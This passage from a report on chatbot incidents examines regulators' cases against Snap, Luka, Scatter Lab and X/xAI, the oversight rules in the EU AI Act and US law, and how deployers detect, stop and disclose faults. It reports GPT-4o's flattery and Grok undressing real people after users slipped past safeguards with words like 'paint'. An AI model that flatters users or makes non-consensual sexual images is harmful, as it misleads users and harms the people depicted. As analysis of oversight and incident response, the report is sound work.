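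The ICO proposed an order that would have stopped Snap from using British users' data for My AI, effectively suspending the chatbot in Britain, until the company produced an acceptable risk assessment. But the ICO cautioned readers of *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) not to conclude that Snap had broken the law.

Snap submitted a fifth assessment on 22 November. It covered seven general risks, including harmful answers and teenagers' reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. In it, Snap gave reasons for each rating and explained which other safeguards it had considered and rejected. Snap revised the notice to users in December and later let parents switch My AI off on a teenager's account.

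The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 without an order or a fine, because Snap's fifth assessment, in place almost nine months after launch, met the legal requirements. In its final decision, the ICO called the risk assessment in the earlier versions "cursory" but made no final finding that they broke the law. It also declined to endorse Snap's conclusions, such as its belief that people would be more cautious about what they told My AI. The decision therefore does not establish that My AI was safe or that its original launch was lawful.

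### Replika

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, suspended the chatbot Replika before completing its investigation. Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, offers users a "virtual friend" that is supposed to improve their emotional wellbeing. Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) reports that the Garante ordered Luka to suspend the service in Italy in February 2023 because of risks to children.

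European data-protection law requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent or a contract with them. The Garante found that Luka had not identified one before 2 February 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, the missing legal bases included one for developing the language model. Luka had also said that children could not use Replika, but it had no way to check users' ages, at registration or afterwards.

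The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 and ordered it to comply with the law. Luka had introduced age checks by then, but the Garante had tested them and found that they still had several faults, according to datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*.

The suspension took effect more than two years before the fine. If the Garante had waited for its final decision, children in Italy could have kept using Replika without an age check throughout the investigation, unless Luka had acted on its own. However, a regulator that acts early may shut down a service before hearing the company's full defence.

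### Lee Luda

The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, in December 2020. Within weeks, users had published its hateful remarks about lesbians, disabled people and others. Scatter Lab suspended the chatbot in January 2021 and apologised.

In a decision announced on 28 April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had trained the chatbot on about 9.4 billion private messages from some 600,000 people. They had uploaded the messages to two other Scatter Lab apps, which analysed conversations between couples. The company had relied on a line in those apps' privacy policies about developing new services, but the commission decided that users could not have expected this to include a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also failed to remove or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses, and had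 collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's consent.

The commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $93,000 at the time, none of them for the hateful remarks. Even if Scatter Lab had obtained everyone's consent and deleted every name, its chatbot could still have insulted lesbians.

The case also shows the limits of reviewing prewritten replies. Lee Luda chose its answers from about 100 million sentences that young women had written, so in theory people could have checked them all before launch. At one sentence a second, this would have taken one person about 15 years of full-time work. Reviewers could still have missed hateful replies, because a sentence such as "I hate them" can be harmless on its own but hateful as an answer to a question about a minority.

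### Grok's images of real people

Grok also edits photographs, and in late December 2025 users began using it in large numbers to undress people. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives a timeline of the launches that made this possible:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Grok can generate images on X |
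| March 2025 | The public @Grok account can generate images, and about a month later it can edit them |
| July 2025 | A new model is better at preserving a real person's face |
| 23–24 December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appears on pictures on X, including other people's |
| 28 December 2025 | xAI and X begin investigating sexualised images |

Before each launch, the companies could have assessed what a user might do with a stranger's photograph. They told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around their safeguards by using innocuous words such as "paint" and "floss". Testers could have tried to misuse the feature with such words before release, but the companies' explanation doesn't show whether anyone did.

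The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Another published estimate for roughly the same period was 1.8 million. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the total but concluded that the images existed, which the companies had not denied. When the commissioner asked for a breakdown of harmful images from Grok's separate app, xAI said it had no reliable way to produce one. Without one, xAI would struggle to tell whether its safeguards were working.

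Several regulators opened inquiries, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. These are the main inquiries into whether X and xAI met their duties:

| Regulator | Opened in 2026 | Main question | Latest published position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator | 12 January | Did X assess and reduce the risk of illegal content? | Open in October, with no provisional finding of a breach |
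| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 15 January | Did X and xAI have consent, and was their use of the data appropriate? | Final report on 11 June: complaint well-founded and not resolved |
| European Commission | 26 January | Did X assess the risks of adding Grok, and report on them first? | Undecided in early December |
| ICO | 3 February | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully and have suitable safeguards? | No view reached when it opened the case |

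#### Canada's final report

Canada's privacy law allows organizations to use personal information only with valid consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. X and xAI argued that users were primarily responsible for the images they created. The commissioner rejected this argument because the companies had built and hosted the tool and offered it to the public as a business. The reasoning resembles that of the *Moffatt* ruling on Air Canada's chatbot.

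The commissioner found that the companies had no valid consent and that a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. By June the companies had added several layers of safeguards but had not shown that these worked, so the commissioner would not treat the complaint as resolved. The companies disagreed with the conclusions but promised some further protections. Under this law, the commissioner can recommend changes but cannot impose a fine.

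#### Ofcom's open case

The UK's Online Safety Act requires a platform to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, and to do so again before making a significant change to its service. The duty took effect on 16 March 2025, before the new image model arrived in July and the "Edit Image" button in December.

In February and March 2026, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using accounts that Ofcom managed, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom has also used its powers to demand information. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports one fault, which in certain circumstances let accounts whose owners had not proved their age reach pornography on X. X fixed the fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

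Ofcom then narrowed its case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints. It made no findings on X's duties to protect children from harmful content, and it may return to them. If it finds grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and consider X's reply before making a final decision. It could then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

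The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also mentions findings, which it credits to Reuters, that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the people shown had not consented. These findings are evidence that the safeguards may have failed, but they did not come from Ofcom.

The law also has a large gap. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate whether Grok's separate app had created illegal images. The Act generally covers a chatbot only if users can share its output with each other, it searches the internet, or it can produce pornography, in which case the duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom's powers over an image therefore depend on where the user asked for it, even when the same model creates it.

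#### The European Commission's open case

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society. X also had to send the Commission a risk assessment report before it added Grok functions with a critical effect on those risks. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists compliance with both duties among the matters under investigation.

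Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. In one, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X or closely enough connected to it. This is a researcher's reading of the law, and the Commission has not ruled on it. If the reports do omit Grok, X would need to show that it assessed Grok's risks elsewhere.

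The case against X could take much longer. On 3 December 2026, the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta can now reply before any final decision, and the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. X would have the same right to reply.

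### Oversight and data protection

The Ofcom and European Commission inquiries come closest to judging oversight, because they examine whether X identified the danger of a feature and did enough to reduce it. Neither has produced a final finding. The ICO's case against Snap also examined an assessment that should have been ready before launch, but under data-protection law. The ICO could still ask about harmful answers and emotional reliance, because that law requires an assessment to cover the effects on people's wider rights.

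The Garante addressed age checks under duties to protect data and children, and the Canadian commissioner addressed Grok's safeguards under consent requirements. The Lee Luda decision hardly concerned oversight of the chatbot's replies. A company can therefore lose a data-protection case and still learn little about who should have stopped the launch. Nor does the closing of such a case mean that the regulator approved the company's testing.

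### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems directly, but most of its duties depend on what a system is for. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots, including ordinary customer-service chatbots, have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that breach this duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but a single line of text is usually enough to comply.

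The rules on human oversight apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess loan applicants, or help decide who receives public benefits. People overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, overrule it and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

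The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026, but postponed them for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Even then, the rules probably won't cover many of the chatbots that have caused trouble. The list doesn't include airline chatbots that explain refunds or city chatbots that answer general questions about business rules. It also omits private renting, so the rules might not cover a leasing chatbot that turned away tenants with housing vouchers. The list does include systems intended to influence how people vote, but it is less clear whether that covers general-purpose chatbots that give voting advice on request, like those in the Dutch test.

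The rules on serious incidents have similar limits and would not cover Moffatt's loss of $650. A company that provides a high-risk system will have to report any serious incident it links to the system, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. A serious incident means a death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

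Since August 2025, suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The duty could cover a death connected with a popular chatbot even if the chatbot is not high-risk.

The Act now also bans AI tools for making sexualised images of people without their consent. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026, nearly a year after the Grok images spread. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed new rules more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. But one advantage of a ban over a duty to assess risks is that a regulator doesn't have to argue about whether the company's assessment was good enough.

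### US laws on companion chatbots

Some American states regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a personal relationship with the user. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Companies must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues.

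California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to publish their procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts and to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide. If a company knows a user is a child, it must suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 243 excludes chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, but a separate California law on access to human agents covers many of them.

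From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This will give the public figures it now lacks, but they could mislead, because a chatbot that repeats a crisis number while the conversation gets worse would produce a high total. A better report would include how often a trained person read the conversation and what happened next, but neither state's law requires human review.

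States can also use general consumer-protection law, which applies whether or not a chatbot meets the definition of a companion, as the states suing OpenAI have done.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US has no equivalent of the duty, enforced by the ICO, to write a risk assessment for every high-risk use of data, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions about their business. On 11 September 2025, it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test their companion chatbots for harm before and after launch, protect children, enforce age limits and make money from users' attention.

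The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. It had published no findings by early 2026, and a similar study of social media companies ran from December 2020 to September 2024. Outsiders could compare companies' release reviews for the first time if the eventual report describes each company's tests, but if it only combines the answers into general conclusions, readers may learn what is common in the industry without learning which company skipped a test.

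The FTC had already investigated one of these chatbots, Snap's My AI. In January 2025, it announced that it had referred a complaint to the Department of Justice alleging that My AI posed risks and harm to young users. It did not publish the complaint, so readers could not examine the evidence. The ICO's 61-page decision is far more informative about Snap's internal assessment of My AI, even though it imposed no penalty.

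## How incidents were detected, stopped and reported

A regulator usually opens its case after a chatbot has done most of its damage. The extent of that damage depends on how quickly the deployer finds out and acts, a period that can be divided into three intervals. Detection time runs from when a fault reaches users to when the first warning reaches the deployer. Decision time runs from that warning to the decision that ends the harm. Repair time runs from that decision until users no longer receive the harmful replies.

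Suppose a shop's chatbot gives 20 customers a day the wrong deadline for returns. The first complaint comes after 30 days, managers take five days to decide what to do, and an engineer takes half a day to correct the chatbot. By then, the chatbot has given 710 customers the wrong deadline. A complaint after 15 days would have spared 300 of them, while an engineer working twice as fast would have spared five.

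### Five incidents compared

A blank cell means that the information is not public or that the accounts conflict.

| Incident | Detection time | Decision time | Repair time | Who noticed first | First remedy | Final remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | None, as the warning came before launch | At least 3 days | 1 to 2 days | OpenAI's expert testers | New system prompt | Rollback |
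| Grok, July 2025 | Up to 13 hours | Over 3 hours, including repair | | | Replies on X switched off | Old instructions deleted |
| Tessa | About 5 to 15 months | Under 24 hours, including repair | | A user | Full shutdown | Full shutdown |
| MyCity | Up to 6 months | About 22 months | Up to 7 days | Reporters | More prominent warning | Full shutdown |
| Air Canada | 86 days or more | 3 days | | A customer | A note to update the chatbot | Payment to the customer, on a tribunal's order |

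The longest known delay was in New York City, which took about 22 months to decide to close its MyCity chatbot. Engineering accounted for little of that delay, since the closure itself took no more than a week. No known repair took longer than a week either.

Someone outside the organisation noticed the problem first in three of the four cases where we know who did. Deployers therefore need a way for complaints to reach someone who can act on them. Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot 86 days after his chat, and the chatbot may have been giving the wrong reply long before the chat. The airline's representative understood the screenshot within three days, but Air Canada has not said when it corrected the chatbot.

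How long Tessa's problem took to detect and stop depends on which complaint counts as the first warning. Futurism reports that Tessa went onto NEDA's website in February 2022 and that Cass added generative AI later that year. The feature had therefore been live for about 5 to 15 months when Sharon Maxwell made the earliest complaint about it that NEDA acknowledges, in May 2023. Cass's chief executive says NEDA had already reported a generated answer in early 2023. If he is right, the decision to take Tessa down took months.

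It is also unclear who first noticed Grok's posts. In its full statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, xAI wrote that it had "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July. But that day Grok's account posted that xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). That wording suggests someone else may have told the company.

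These five incidents became public because somebody noticed them. The table leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, so we can't use it to estimate how long detection usually takes.

### Ways to stop harmful replies

A deployer has five main remedies. The speeds here are rough and assume that staff have prepared the remedy in advance.

| Remedy | What staff do | Speed | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
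| Prompt patch | Add or change a written instruction | Minutes to hours | The model may not follow it, and it can affect unrelated answers |
| Filter | Block certain questions or replies | Hours | It blocks harmless messages and misses harmful ones in new wording |
| Feature switch | Turn off one function and leave the rest running | Minutes | Users lose the function |
| Rollback | Restore an earlier version | Minutes for a prompt, about a day for ChatGPT's model | Improvements disappear and old faults return |
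| Full shutdown | Withdraw the chatbot | Minutes | Users lose the service, and human staff may get more work |

Staff can combine a quick remedy with a lasting one, as OpenAI did when it patched GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling back the update. A patch is easy to write, but staff still have to test it, because an instruction to be less flattering could make the chatbot cold towards someone who is grieving.

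Filters that block only harmful replies are hard to write. If NEDA had blocked every reply containing the word "calories", it would have stopped some of Tessa's diet advice, but it would also have blocked a reply that gently discouraged a user from counting calories.

Switching off a single feature limits the disruption if the fault is confined to that feature. xAI turned off Grok's public replies on X and left its other services running. A full shutdown is safer when nobody knows how far the fault extends, but users may have nowhere else to go. NEDA withdrew Tessa days before human staff were due to leave its helpline, and Fortune (2023) reported that it was unclear how the charity would staff the line.

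A more prominent warning isn't among the remedies because it doesn't correct the chatbot's answers. By January 2026, for example, visitors had to accept the MyCity chatbot's limitations before using it, The Markup reported.

### What a rollback needs

A rollback needs a complete copy of a version that was safe. The copy has to include the model, system prompt, settings, filters and the code that assembles the model's input, because a change to any of them can affect the replies. It should also be stored separately from the live system. xAI left retired instructions in Grok's code, and an update accidentally reactivated them.

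Some chatbots have no safe version to restore. MyCity gave illegal advice in the first published tests, and nobody has identified an earlier version that didn't. Tessa had a better version, the scripted programme, but NEDA would have needed Cass's help to restore it.

When a company restores an old version of a chatbot, that version also has to work with the current data. Suppose a bank updates its chatbot on Monday and reconverts its documents with new software that turns text into lists of numbers for retrieval. On Wednesday, it restores the old chatbot but keeps the new document data. The old software converts customers' questions differently, so the search returns irrelevant passages.

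The bank could restore Monday's stored documents too, but then the chatbot would quote Monday's interest rates. The solution is to keep the current documents and convert them again with the old software. Engineers should rehearse this before an update, since the conversion may take hours and customers will get bad answers in the meantime.

Finally, someone on duty needs permission to order the rollback, and the deployer should protect staff who act in good faith on a false alarm. An employee who expects blame for an unnecessary rollback will probably delay the decision to wait for more evidence.

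### People who already have the wrong answer

Rolling back a model changes only its future replies. After OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o, a user who had already received chatbot praise for a reckless business plan could still put their savings into it. Neither OpenAI's longer review nor xAI's full statement lists contacting affected users as a remedy.

To contact affected customers, a deployer first has to search its logs for the wrong claim, including different wordings of it, and read a sample to check that the search works.

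A deployer may have deleted some of the logs before it learns of a fault. If it keeps conversations for 30 days and learns of the fault after 86, it has lost the logs for about two-thirds of that time. The remaining logs may not contain names. An airline can contact a customer who was logged in, but a city can't easily reach someone who used its chatbot anonymously. For those people, the deployer can publish the exact wrong answer, the dates and the correction.

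The message to affected users should explain what was wrong, what is correct and how to claim for any loss. An email that mentions a conversation about an eating disorder could reveal the illness to anyone who shares the inbox, so a neutral notice inside the user's account would be safer.

Flattery is much harder to correct in this way than a false refund deadline because it has no fixed wording to search for. OpenAI could still have shown all users a notice that ChatGPT had been too agreeable that weekend and suggested they reconsider any important advice it had given them.

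### Why database counts are not incident rates

To learn how often chatbots fail, one might turn to the public incident databases. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, use three of them:

- The AI Incident Database (AIID) gives each incident a number, as public catalogues of software flaws do, and collects the reports about it.
- AIAAIC, which stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also covers simpler algorithms and pays particular attention to harm to society.
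- The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers incidents and hazards from news around the world in close to real time.

These incident collections are useful for finding cases and comparing what happened in them. Their totals are not incident rates, because a rate also depends on the number of conversations in which something could have gone wrong. If one chatbot has ten recorded incidents in a billion conversations and another has two in a million, the second has fewer incidents but a rate 200 times as high.

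The totals also depend on what journalists notice. One rude reply from a famous company's chatbot may make headlines, while a small landlord's chatbot may turn people away for a year without being reported. A rise in the count could therefore come from more harm, more chatbots, more press coverage or a better search for incidents by the people who run the database.

Even a single event can be hard to count. *Cass*, the AI Incident Database's page on the supplier of the Tessa chatbot, lists Tessa's diet advice as one incident with 46 reports. It dates the incident to 29 May 2023, months after Cass added the generative feature. The Air Canada case appears in all three databases, so adding their totals would count it three times.

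### How organisations respond

Popchanovska and colleagues used the databases to study what happens after an incident. They had the language model GPT-5-mini list the actions reported in one news article for each of 9,705 entries. The model found no actions for 2,803 entries, and a formatting error removed nine more, which left 6,893 to classify.

The model then gave each entry up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response. The researchers had started with 23 from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, then added nine. Seven of the nine belong to four new types:

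| Response type | Examples | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive | Disabling a feature, pausing use in one country | 19.5–25.2% |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement | Lawsuits, court orders, regulators' fines | 33.5–44.6% |
| Financial, economic and market | Compensation, settlements, removal from an app store | 12.6–15.8% |
| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act | 3.3–4.4% |

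Each range runs from the lowest to the highest figure among the three databases. An entry can have several types of response, and between 53% and 62% of entries had at least one of these four.

Denial is probably more common than the table suggests because, as Popchanovska and colleagues point out, journalists rarely have anything to report when a company stays silent or delays. They describe denial as friction because it withholds information that regulators, courts and the public need before they can act. This can lengthen decision time. Legal responses may be overrepresented because lawsuits make news, unlike most engineering repairs.

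To check the labels, two people independently classified 300 of the entries. The researchers measured agreement between two raters by dividing the number of labels they shared by the number of different labels either had used. If one rater chose "investigation" and "lawsuit" and the other chose "lawsuit" and "compensation", their agreement would be one in three, or 0.33. Agreement was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each of them.

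The model was therefore about as consistent as a person at a task that involves a lot of judgement. But the raters and the model worked only from the category names, so the test doesn't show how well the labels match the categories' definitions.

Some labels are plainly wrong. One entry concerns a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as the killer of two of his sons. The model recorded a restriction for this entry, but the article described Apple's suspension of a different product, its news summaries.

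A separate check found that 86.7% of 375 extracted statements were faithful to their articles. Most of the others left out a qualification or who made the claim, which can make a company's promise look like an established fact. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that even a correctly recorded response may never have been carried out, and they did not measure whether any response worked. The study is good evidence of what the press reports after an incident, but it doesn't show which remedy a deployer should choose.

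### A supplier's survey of rollbacks

The databases miss incidents that companies keep private, but a survey could help identify some of them. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations with a live AI agent for customer communications had shut one down or rolled it back. Sinch sells communications services to businesses and argues that they need better communications infrastructure.

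According to Sinch's *About "The AI Production Paradox" research* (2026), an outside panel recruited 2,527 managers and executives in ten countries in January 2026. All worked on AI communications at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Sinch paid for the survey, which excluded organisations with no plans to use AI in customer communications. About 62% of respondents already had an agent in use, so the 74% figure is probably based on about 1,570 answers.

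The question asked whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) gives the answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, because of exposed personal data | 30.7% |
| Yes, because of hallucination or risk to the brand | 20.8% |
| Yes, because the organisation could not audit the agent properly | 16.8% |
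| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% |
| No | 22.8% |
| Don't know | 3% |

Companies were asked in the survey whether they had withdrawn an agent, so the results don't support the claim in Sinch's *When AI chatbots fail* (2026) that three in four deployed chatbots have failed. A company with 50 agents could answer yes after withdrawing one for a day, even if it acted before any customer was harmed. If 100 companies had ten agents each and 74 of those companies each withdrew one, 7.4% of the agents would have been withdrawn.

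Of the organisations that called their safeguards fully mature, 81% reported rolling back an agent. Sinch thinks this is because they detect more failures, which is plausible, but they may also have run more agents for longer, or improved their safeguards after an earlier failure prompted them to. Technical leaders reported rollbacks more often than business leaders (77% versus 69%), so some executives may not know what their engineers have withdrawn.

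### What the published accounts leave out

A useful post-incident review covers the timeline, the cause, missed warnings, the people affected, the remedy and a later check that the remedy worked. Only two of the five organisations, OpenAI and xAI, published detailed reviews of their incidents. For the other three, the table uses their public statements and their replies to reporters, auditors or the customer.

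| Item | OpenAI | xAI | NEDA | New York City | Air Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Yes, by day | Yes, except for the first bad reply | Only the shutdown | Updates by month | No |
| Cause | Yes, as an early assessment | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Missed warnings | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| People affected | No | No | A count of messages | No | No |
| Remedy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A promised update |
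| Later check | Yes, with scores | Yes, without results | No | A disputed accuracy rate | No |

xAI was unusually specific about the cause. It published 11 retired instructions that the update had restored and blamed three of them. One of the others told Grok that it had to mention any news or world event related to a post. With the full list, outsiders can at least try the instructions on another model.

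OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing its testers' doubts, because the admission could help someone suing the company. In a U.S. Senate letter, members of Congress asked xAI whether tests before the May and July updates had shown warning signs, but xAI's published statement doesn't address that question.

Outsiders supplied much of the missing information about the other incidents. Journalists found the October 2022 complaint about Tessa, although NEDA's chief executive had said the charity hadn't seen such comments before, according to Nerdbot (2023). Reporters documented the MyCity chatbot's illegal advice, and the Comptroller recalculated its accuracy. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal established the dates, the airline's admission and the customer's loss, but not why the chatbot was wrong.

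Nobody has published a reliable count of the people affected in any of the five incidents. NEDA's figure of about 25 unhealthy messages covers one weekend, and its chief executive said in one statement that Tessa had more than 2,500 users in total and in another that it had 5,200. The companies could often estimate the number affected. xAI could count the accounts that received a reply from Grok during the 16 hours and have people grade a random sample of the replies. OpenAI could have measured sycophancy in a sample of conversations from the weekend of its own incident, as it later did when it compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

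Users can learn whether the repair worked only from the later check. OpenAI published its check about three months after the rollback, as sycophancy scores for GPT-5. xAI reran the threads that had triggered Grok's worst replies but did not publish what the repaired model wrote.
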